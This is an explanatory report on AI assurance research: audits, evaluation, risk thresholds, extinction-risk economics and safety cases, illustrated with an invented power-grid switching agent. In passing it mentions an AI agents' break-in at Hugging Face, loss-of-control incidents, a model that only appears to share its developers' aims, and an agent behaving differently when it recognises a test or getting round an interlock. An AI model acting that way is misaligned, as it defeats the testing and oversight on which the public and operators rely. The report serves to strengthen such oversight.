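# Reducing catastrophic risk from AI while widening its use: the role of assurance research

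## What assurance is and how it can lower risk

Assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use, and of judging how much to trust that evidence. It matters most when someone proposes to give a system a consequential role, one in which its errors or misconduct could do serious harm before people can correct them. Those who must approve such a role, such as a hospital board or the operator of a power network, seldom built the system and usually cannot examine its internal workings, so they rely on evidence that others have gathered. Much of the current debate concerns frontier AI, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define in *Frontier AI Auditing* as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

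### The terms, on one case

Assurance includes gathering and weighing evidence about a system with a particular use in mind. Brakes that are good enough for town driving, for example, may be unfit for towing a caravan down a mountain pass. Evaluation means measuring what a system can do or how it behaves, as when a mechanic measures the thickness of the brake pads and the distance the car needs to stop from 50 km/h. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, as when she compares an old invoice that lists new pads with the pads on the wheels. Software engineers can sometimes verify a claim by mathematical proof, which they call formal verification. In an audit, a licensed examiner goes through the garage's records, equipment and working practices to establish whether its claims are true. Assurance also considers mitigations, which are measures that make a harm less likely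 or less severe, such as new pads, a lower speed limit and seat belts.

A brake inspection makes driving safer only if people act on the result, as when the owner pays for a repair or the authorities keep the car off the road. Suppose that 10 in every 100 cars have dangerous brakes, that inspectors spot eight of the ten, and that six of those eight owners repair the car or stop driving it. Four dangerous cars would remain on the road. If inspectors spotted all ten but no owner acted on the finding, all ten would remain.

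Authors use these terms differently, most of all "verification". Brundage and colleagues apply it to any specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a research agenda that Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues drew up around a conference of AI scientists and officials. It uses "verification" more narrowly, to mean showing that a system meets its specification, the definition of how it should behave ("did I build the system right?"). It uses "validation" for whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs ("did I build the right system?").

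Both questions would matter if, for example, a company offered the operator of a national electricity grid an AI agent for switching operations (opening and closing the circuit breakers that route power). The agent might meet every line of its specification and still be unsafe, because the specification doesn't cover two storms arriving together. The operator needs to check both that the agent meets its specification and that it is safe, and the wider sense of verification covers both checks.

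### Which risks are at stake

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the loss of essential services across a country. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes a permanent dystopia in this category. A nationwide blackout lasting weeks would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover from it.

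Four main routes lead to harm on this scale. In misuse, people with harmful aims use a capable model to do what they could not have done alone, such as making a dangerous pathogen. In loss of control, a system behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and people cannot detect or correct the behaviour, or the system resists their attempts to do so. In model theft, someone steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can then run it without the developer's safeguards. In simultaneous failure, one fault brings down many services that depend on the same model or provider.

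Audits of developers, as Brundage and colleagues design them, cover only some of these routes. They include misuse, unintended behaviour (which for them includes loss of control) and information security, because a company's action or inaction leads directly to the harm. They exclude structural risks, such as a society becoming more vulnerable to power cuts because its whole economy relies on AI. That gap matters for infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, observe that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, while AI itself needs data centres, power and water. In 2024 they had warned that vital systems were concentrated in a handful of cloud companies, and several large outages have followed. The invented grid agent would probably run on computers powered by the network it switches. An audit could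 find no fault with its developer without examining this mutual dependence, which someone with a view of the whole network would have to assess.

### Three ways assurance lowers risk

Assurance can lower risk by finding faults that developers then repair, by stopping unsafe deployments, and by giving developers a reason to take more care.

Of the ways assurance can lower risk, the repair of faults has the most direct evidence. Brundage and colleagues report that two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then addressed them. This works only if testers can get to a fault early enough and the developer can make a lasting repair. Getting to faults early enough has been a weak point. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful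 external testing* (2026), tests of a model's final version could not have caught the problem behind the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion, since its business is testing models and it has been preparing to work inside developers. But the point about timing doesn't depend on Apollo's authority, because if a developer uses a model internally for months before release, a test in the last week cannot prevent harm in the months before it.

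When testers find a fault that nobody knows how to repair, the finding protects people only if it comes before the system is in use and someone with the power to block its release acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about outside evaluations, which "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Developers sometimes do hold models back. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that had not met safety standards. The pauses were voluntary and the companies themselves gave the reasons for them, so this is weak evidence of what either company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

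Rejecting a system also lowers risk only to the extent that whatever replaces it is safer. If the grid operator turns down the agent and buys a worse one that nobody has examined, the public is no safer.

Assurance may also encourage greater care. Many drivers replace worn brake pads because they know an inspection is coming, and Brundage and colleagues expect that AI developers may similarly invest in stronger mitigations earlier if they anticipate independent review. Without such review, they note, buyers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones that make the same claims while spending less on safety. The effect on developers' behaviour is a prediction, and its size is unknown. It depends on developers expecting a check that they cannot easily game, and on a bad result losing them sales, insurance cover or permission to deploy. Participation also has to be wide, since a scheme that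 only careful companies join adds to their costs and leaves the public exposed to the weakest developers. Even so, greater care may prove the most valuable of the three effects, because it can improve systems, and parts of systems, that no assessor tests.

### The second purpose: confident adoption

Brundage and colleagues give two main motives for auditing frontier developers, which are to improve safety and security outcomes and to let people invest in and deploy AI with more confidence. On the second, they argue that most enterprises and public agencies lack the staff to evaluate a frontier model, and that a shared independent assessment would keep them from duplicating one another's work. The law is also unsettled, so a court may later find that a company was negligent to deploy AI today if something goes wrong. An audit on file would help the company show that it had taken recognised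 precautions. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised, and audits could supply the data they need to price cover. *The Singapore Consensus* expresses a broader hope that trust will let people "embrace AI with confidence" and leave room for innovation without a backlash.

This matters to the public as well as to businesses. If the grid agent could restore power to hospitals faster than human controllers can, then refusing to use it when it is safe enough would also lead to deaths. But the benefits for adoption are still largely extrapolated from other industries, because frontier AI auditing, in the full sense that Brundage and colleagues give the term, did not yet exist in January 2026, as they acknowledged.

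Reducing catastrophic risk from AI and widening its use largely call for the same work, with independent assessors, good access and plain reporting, but they differ in how much evidence is enough. Some audits reduce uncertainty for a private decision, while others must support commitments between parties who have little reason to trust each other. Brundage and colleagues argue that a single standard would either weaken the audits that must be strongest or make the lighter ones needlessly burdensome, so they propose a graded scale of AI Assurance Levels. How much evidence is enough also depends on who bears the loss. A company can lose no more than it owns, so as a buyer it may reasonably accept evidence that doesn't rule out a small chance of a national disaster, but the people who would live through that disaster have reason to ask for more.

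Confident adoption also means more use, which can raise the total risk even as each system becomes safer. Suppose, again only for illustration, that ten national grids run switching agents and that each agent has a 2 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a nationwide failure. That gives an expected 0.002 failures a year. If audits halve the risk per agent, and the resulting confidence raises the number of grids from ten to 40, the expected number doubles to 0.004. The wider use may still be worthwhile if the agents prevent more blackouts than they cause, but an audit of one agent cannot show whether they do. If all 40 grids run the same model, several may also fail on the same day, leaving neighbouring countries unable to help each other.

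### From safety engineering to AI

Other industries used assurance to reduce risk and widen the use of their technologies before AI did. According to Brundage and colleagues, approval of medicines before sale became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people. In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced some mandatory certification, because they believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. A crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led to much stricter standards. Aviation and nuclear power later came to treat safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and procedures, and developed methods such as hazard analysis and the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

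These methods do not carry over to AI unchanged. An introductory brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that control theory lets engineers build aircraft and cars and validate that their chance of failure is extremely low, whereas machine learning, in which a computer forms its own associations from data, offers no such guarantee. A learned system may fail the first time it encounters a situation that nobody foresaw.

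In September 2018, the AI company DeepMind opened its safety blog with a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, 2018). Specification concerns whether a system's behaviour matches what its designers really want. Robustness concerns whether it stays within safe limits when conditions change or when someone feeds it misleading inputs. Ortega and Maini used "assurance" to mean that people can understand and control a system while it operates, by monitoring it and enforcing restrictions on it. CSET uses the same three categories and emphasises human operators' ability to analyse and understand the system.

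The meaning of assurance has since shifted. *The Singapore Consensus* uses the term for the process of determining whether a system performs as intended, and puts monitoring and intervention under the separate heading of control. This newer usage separates evidence from mitigation. For the agent on the grid, a record of everything it did is evidence, while a switch that disconnects it is a mitigation that still has to be verified to work.

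Attention has widened from the model to the company that builds it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended internal and external audits of developers in 2023, but at the end of 2025 Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, describes a commitment by the heads of frontier companies to host independent evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

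### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI systems are taking on consequential work faster than institutions are learning to check them. Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates has announced that agents will run half of its public sector, and Pendleton and colleagues find that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than the technology can be safeguarded. California is suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, including the one at Hugging Face. Yet much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The rules are also unsettled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a US law that would require testing and audits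 and let a regulator ban a model's release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see a parallel with AI and warn that changing course may be prohibitively expensive once operators have built it into the grid.

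## Defining the new role and the risk it may carry

Before anyone can judge whether a system is safe enough, someone has to write down what it will do. An "AI agent for the grid" might draft switching plans for an engineer to read, or it might open circuit breakers across the country at night with nobody watching. The same model could do either job, and a good record at drafting plans is weak evidence that it can safely open breakers unsupervised.

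### Describing the role

How much harm an error can do depends mainly on what the system may do without approval, how many copies of it run, how fast an error spreads, whether people can undo the damage, and what else depends on the system. The invented grid agent shows why a description should cover all five. All figures in this example are illustrative. The agent carries out one million switching actions a year and brings a yearly benefit of $200 million, mostly by shortening power cuts. A national blackout would cost $50 billion.

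The operator lets the agent open and close breakers on the high-voltage network without asking, except on lines that feed nuclear power stations, where a human controller must confirm. A list of permitted commands is not enough, because an agent that can edit the maintenance schedule can take a line out of service without touching a breaker. An agent that fails to isolate a damaged line can also do as much harm as one that opens the wrong breaker. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 on AI in federal agencies, includes cases where an application "silently declines to take an action" among the risks of using AI.

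Suppose the operator runs twelve copies of the model, one for each region. The extra copies add capacity but very little backup, because they all share the same flaws, whereas twelve human controllers would have different habits and make different mistakes. If an unusual pattern of sensor readings misleads one copy, a storm that produces the pattern in every region may mislead them all within the hour.

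When a power line disconnects, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect too. A controller who needs two minutes to understand an alarm cannot stop a cascade that ends within one. Human oversight protects the network only against errors that spread more slowly than people can respond, so the description of the role should state how quickly errors can spread and how long people need to respond.

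An operator can close a wrongly opened breaker within seconds if nothing else has changed. Restoring power to a whole country takes far longer, and replacing a burnt-out transformer can take more than a year. People also need a way to run the grid without the agent. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing a high-impact system that performs badly, and on the grid such a plan would depend on keeping enough trained controllers to run the network by hand. Hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks would rely on the agent's switching, so the plan has to work while they are short of power.

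A description also goes out of date. OMB uses the term "significant modification" for a change to an application, or to the conditions of its use, that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A change of context, scope or purpose can be enough. If the operator approves the agent for routine switching and later uses it to restore power after storms, that is a new role, even though the software is the same.

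### Where official lists draw the line

Governments have drawn up lists of AI uses that need extra scrutiny. Under memorandum M-25-21, a US federal agency's use of AI is "high-impact" when the system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, among other things, civil rights, human health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The memorandum also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, beginning with the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. A use is still high-impact if a human oversees it, so requiring a person to confirm the grid agent's actions would not change its classification.

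For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process. Someone in the agency who took no part in development must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Agencies must also report each such use individually, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). The chief AI officer can exempt small, short pilots by certifying them, and can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum covers only federal agencies' own use of AI, so it would not bind a private network operator.

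The EU's AI Act has a narrower category for infrastructure. It classifies AI as high-risk when it is intended to be used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55* of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property. According to the recital, their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary economic activity.

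The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover this category but are not binding. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that a system can be high-risk even with a human involved, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The duties for infrastructure will not apply until December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*.

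Under the EU wording, whether the grid agent counts as a safety component could depend on what its developer sells it to do. An agent sold to isolate damaged lines directly protects the network. But if the developer sells the same agent to make power transmission cheaper, a lawyer could argue that it is not a safety component, even though it would operate the same breakers and could cause the same blackout. That argument is harder to make under the American definition, which depends on the effect of the system's output.

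Neither category depends on how many copies run or how fast their errors spread. An operator can learn from the lists that a use needs scrutiny, but not how much risk it may carry.

### Risk that builds up across approvals

An authority that approves AI roles one at a time may never assess their combined risk. If it approves 20 roles, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of blacking out the country, it has accepted an average of one blackout every 500 years. If the public would tolerate only one blackout in 10,000 years from all the AI on the grid, each of the 20 roles could have a chance of no more than 1 in 200,000 a year.

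Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a limit covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, because each scenario is a smaller part of the total risk. Their example is the American rules for rocket launches, which once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). The regulator later replaced these with a single combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total. Launch companies could then trade one danger against another, but they could not increase the total risk they were allowed by dividing the launch into more categories.

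Adding up the risks of each role gives only a first estimate of the total. Roles that share a model may fail together, so that failures come on fewer days but each of those days is much worse. Roles can also undermine one another. An agent that forecasts demand may be safe only if the switching agent corrects its errors, while the engineers who approved the switching agent assumed that the forecasts would be accurate. Each approval looks sound on its own, but the combined risk is higher than the sum of the risks estimated for each role.

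Small extensions build up in the same way. An operator might extend the agent from 10 substations to 20, then to 40, and find each step minor compared with what it has already allowed. M-25-21 partly addresses this by requiring an agency's chief AI officer to track high-impact uses centrally, but each impact assessment still covers a single use. To close the gap, someone has to set a limit on the total harm and count every approval against it. On a power network, this would have to be a regulator, because the operator doesn't control the AI that its customers and suppliers run.

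### Ways of setting a tolerable risk

The most direct method is to set a maximum frequency for a given harm. Suppose the regulator will tolerate one national blackout caused by the agent in 10,000 years. If the agent takes one million actions a year, the limit is 1 blackout per 10 billion actions, and confirming that by trial alone would take tens of billions of actions. Multiplying the tolerated yearly frequency by the $50 billion loss from a blackout gives a loss budget of $5 million a year, the average yearly blackout damage that the agent may cause.

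Limits from other industries can help once they are converted to the same units. Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The grid agent's limit of 1 in 10 billion per action looks stricter, but the agent takes about 114 actions an hour, so its hourly limit is about 11 in a billion, about eleven times looser than aviation's. This average also obscures how much the risk varies, since nearly all the danger may lie in a few thousand actions taken during storms.

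Limits set in other industries do not settle how much risk AI's new role may carry. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

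A simple comparison of costs and benefits would allow the grid agent to carry far more risk. Its yearly benefit of $200 million is 0.4% of the $50 billion loss, so it would break even if it blacked out the country once every 250 years. The limit in the example is 40 times stricter, so whoever sets it must be giving weight to something the averages leave out, such as the unfairness of imposing a disaster on people who gain little from the agent, or doubt about the estimates.

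British safety law instead requires that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Many industries combine this with two fixed limits. In UK nuclear power, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The ALARP duty applies between such limits.

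If the grid agent just meets its limit, a device that halves the blackout risk would save an average of $2.5 million a year. The operator would have to install it if it cost $1 million a year, and probably if it cost $4 million, but not if it cost $100 million. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find the standard vague and say it stifles innovation. One advantage over a fixed limit alone is that a company must keep looking for improvements after it meets the limit.

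Another method measures the risk a system adds to what people already face. Suppose human controllers cause a national blackout once in 4,000 years on average and the agent would cause one once in 8,000. The agent fails the fixed limit, but the country would be safer with it. A regulator that refused it would be choosing the more dangerous option, unless the estimate for the agent were much less reliable. That could be the case if people had run the network for decades and the agent for only a month.

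Koessler and colleagues recommend this method where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They insist on absolute figures, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the baseline is harder. If each developer compares its model with those that rivals have released or are about to release, every new model adds little risk by comparison, and developers can all use each other's models to justify acting recklessly. Fixing the baseline at a date before any of the models existed would avoid this.

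All these methods need an estimate of risk, and for frontier AI such estimates are poor. The worst events are rare, and researchers have few past incidents to learn from and do not understand well why the systems fail. Developers have therefore relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. One example is being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon. Thresholds are easier to check than risk, but they are only a stand-in for it, because the danger from a model also depends on who can use it, how many of those people mean harm and how well society has prepared.

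Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define a tolerable level of risk, model how harm could arise to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base decisions mainly on those capabilities. They also warn that a strict numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and suggest that outside assessors each estimate a single step on the path to harm. Their scheme suits a developer deciding whether to release a general-purpose model. The grid operator's decision is narrower. It concerns one harm, and there are decades of records on how networks fail, so the operator can rely more on a frequency limit. The computing power used in training, another common threshold, is useful only for identifying models that need closer examination.

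### When the possible loss is human extinction

The cost of a blackout can be roughly estimated, and the country recovers. The most advanced AI could cause human extinction, but it could also make economic growth much faster. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) examines how much of this extinction risk a society should accept. The formulas and figures here come from Jones's 2023 working paper.

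In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption per person at a rate g, such as 10% a year, and each year of use carries a probability δ of ending humanity. A single planner chooses T, the number of years to use AI. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, the model assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever.

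One more year of AI puts everything that people enjoy in life at risk with probability δ. If u(c) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consumption c, the expected cost is δ × u(c). The gain is the extra wellbeing from g per cent more consumption, which is g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

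Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and c* is the level of consumption at which society should stop using the AI. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, since a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the ratio g/δ is 10, so society should keep using the AI until growth has raised the value of a year of life from 6 to 10 years of consumption.

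How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before society stops. That takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is 3, society stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

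If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, below today's 6, and the planner should not use the AI at all, whichever of these values γ takes.

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when AI is adopted, and AI can extend lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may halve, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner should accept.

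| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, while longer lives justify a large one. The ceiling on wellbeing limits the value of wealth but not of extra years of life, which are in the same units as the years that extinction would destroy. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year before counting deaths. Adding the death rate raises this to 2% without AI and 1.5% with it, so a stream of future life is worth a third more with AI. That alone would justify a risk of up to 25%, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the justified risk.

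None of these percentages justifies deploying a real system. Jones calls his values for δ "completely made up", and his purpose is to show which assumptions most affect the answer. A limit of this kind would also apply to all the world's AI combined. If a society accepted a total risk of 2% and a hundred approvals each added 0.1 percentage points, the total would be 10%, five times the limit.

### Waiting for a safer system

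Jones's planner cannot make the AI safer by waiting, though Jones acknowledges that delay may be better while safety is still improving. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) mainly asks how long to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

He first compares launching now with never launching. People have on average 40 years left to live, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. This limit depends heavily on how long people would live after a successful launch. It would be 33% if they lived for 60 more years rather than 1,400, and 50% if their remaining life expectancy doubled, as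 in Jones's model but without discounting.

Delaying a launch gives researchers time to reduce its risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. If people have 40 years left on average, roughly 2.5% of them die each year. If a year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, waiting would raise a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to about 83% (0.975 × 0.85), so it is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 5% and another year would cut it only to 4%, waiting would lower that chance from 95% to about 94%, so it is better to launch.

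In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is less than ten years. The delay is short when safety work goes very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the delay, since the extra centuries then count for less. A large enough improvement in the quality of life shortens it.

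For many settings, Bostrom finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. The result depends on the assumptions that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the real system to study, and that catastrophe is possible only at launch. But a developer has to run a dangerous system to study it, and the system could escape or cause harm during the pause.

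He adds safety tests to this model. A system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing. These tests expose very dangerous systems but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still improve the outcome if the planner acts on the results by launching early after a run of passes and continuing to work after failures.

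Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in the *Optimal timing for superintelligence* discussion on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would cite the paper's calculations to support a vague case for acceleration. Someone replied that concern for existing people is one component of a fuller moral view, and not the stance Bostrom would endorse all things considered. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by coming so early that people refuse a later one, or by moving development into military programmes.

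### What the models take for granted

Both of Jones's models assume that the planner knows the risk. Suppose instead that the risk, δ, is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. Under logarithmic utility, his formula implies using the AI for about seven and a half years, which raises expected welfare by only 0.6% compared with never starting. A planner who learned the true figure first would use the AI for 40 years if it was 1% and not at all if it was 2%, which raises expected welfare by about 5.9%. In this example, nearly all the benefit of the technology comes from knowing how dangerous it is. No real test is that accurate, but the calculation shows why assurance can be very valuable to people who want the growth.

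The risk estimate for the grid agent is uncertain too. Suppose the engineers estimate one blackout in 10,000 years but admit a 10% chance that they have overlooked something and the true figure is one in 100 years. The expected frequency is then about one in 900 years, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possible oversight. Refining the main estimate would hardly change the result, so the engineers should spend their time looking for what they may have missed.

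The planner in these models also bears every cost and receives every benefit. In reality, several companies and governments make the decisions, and each stands to lose only part of what it puts at risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that it is rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

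The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the grid. If the operator collects the whole $200 million benefit and can lose no more than its $2 billion of assets, it would break even with one blackout every ten years, while the country would break even with one every 250 years. The operator should therefore not set its own limit. People who share the risk may also disagree about it. Jones points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption and may accept gambles that rich people would refuse. Bostrom expects the old and the sick to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy would.

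Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, if AI makes consumption infinite but does not lengthen lives, reducing the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

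The second result is not very reliable. With these numbers, the discount rate including deaths is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a fall of half a percentage point makes the future eleven times more valuable. The result also assumes that people would never live longer without taking the gamble. If slower medical research could halve the death rate in a century or two, a planner who cared about the distant future would have good reason to wait for it.

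Bostrom leaves future generations out of his calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he says in the preface to an online version that anyone judging the best timing overall would have to consider other important factors. According to his summary of earlier work, even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk. One contributor to a discussion of the paper observed that voters and governments place little weight on people who might live millennia from now, but this observation doesn't show that they are right to do so.

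Finally, the models differ from most real decisions in how reversible the choice is. Jones's planner chooses once and cannot learn from early problems. Starting is less dangerous if people can stop after a warning. If they cannot, waiting has extra value because it keeps both options open. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), who show that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are partly irreversible. Delay also does irreversible harm, because people die while waiting for a cure.

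The grid operator has some control over how easily it can reverse its decision to use the agent. It can withdraw the agent at the first sign of trouble if it keeps enough trained controllers to take over the network within minutes. Dismissing them to save money would make every later decision about the agent harder to reverse, so the operator should subtract the cost of keeping them from the yearly benefit of $200 million.

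## Making the case that a system is safe enough

The grid operator now has a description of the agent's role and a limit of one national blackout in 10,000 years. It still needs a reason to believe that the agent will stay within that limit. Trials alone cannot provide that reason, so the operator has to combine test results with other evidence. A safety case is the document that sets out how the combined evidence supports that belief.

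According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rise flats have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of frontier AI should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do this. Its definition of developers excludes companies that build products on someone else's model. The company that sells the grid agent may well be one of these. If so, the operator needs both the model developer's safety case and a second one about switching breakers, which the model developer is not in a position to write.

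### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "the agent will cause no more than one national blackout in 10,000 years". The claim holds only in a stated setting. For the agent, that setting is a named version of the model in the role the operator has described. The author divides the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check and gathers evidence for each.

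A safety case needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. If the agent caused no blackouts in 10,000 simulated storms, the author must still explain why the simulated storms resemble real ones. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, criticise a published AI safety case framework for leaving out this argument. The framework puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, so the reader has to guess why the evidence is enough.

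A useful case also records the doubts that would defeat it if they proved correct. The simulator may be faulty, real storms may differ from simulated ones, or the author may have left out a sub-claim because nobody thought of the danger it would address.

Engineers often draw the whole argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each goal to the goals and evidence beneath it. Feakins and colleagues offer one for a frontier model. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context. Below that they place two dangers: hazardous output about weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger they ask what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. They add a separate entry for confidence that the list is complete. The evidence boxes contain placeholders, such as a fall of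 "X%" in harmful outputs, so the diagram shows how to structure a case but not whether anyone could find convincing evidence for it.

### A short case for the grid agent

Suppose the operator installs an interlock, a separate device between the agent and the breakers that blocks any command that would overload the remaining lines. The figures are again illustrative.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
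|---|---|---|
| The agent issues a dangerous command no more than once in 100,000 actions | Simulated storms; months in which the agent proposed commands and people carried them out | Storms unlike any in the simulator; an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| The interlock lets through no more than 1 in 100,000 dangerous commands | Mathematical proof about its software; bench tests of the device | An out-of-date map of the network |
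| The agent cannot bypass or alter the interlock | Inspection of the agent's permissions; attempts by specialists to get round the device | A forgotten maintenance account; access to the maintenance schedule |
| If the agent fails to isolate a damaged line, ordinary protection equipment does it | Maintenance records; performance in past faults | Settings that engineers changed to suit the agent |
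| Controllers can take over before a slow-moving error becomes a national blackout | Unannounced drills | Staff cuts; errors that spread faster than in the drills |

The first two rows show why dividing the top claim helps. At one million actions a year, the agent would issue ten dangerous commands a year. If the interlock missed one in 100,000 of them, and every miss blacked out the country, there would be one blackout in 10,000 years. That is one in 10 billion actions, a failure rate nobody can test for, but a good simulator can test for a rate of 1 in 100,000.

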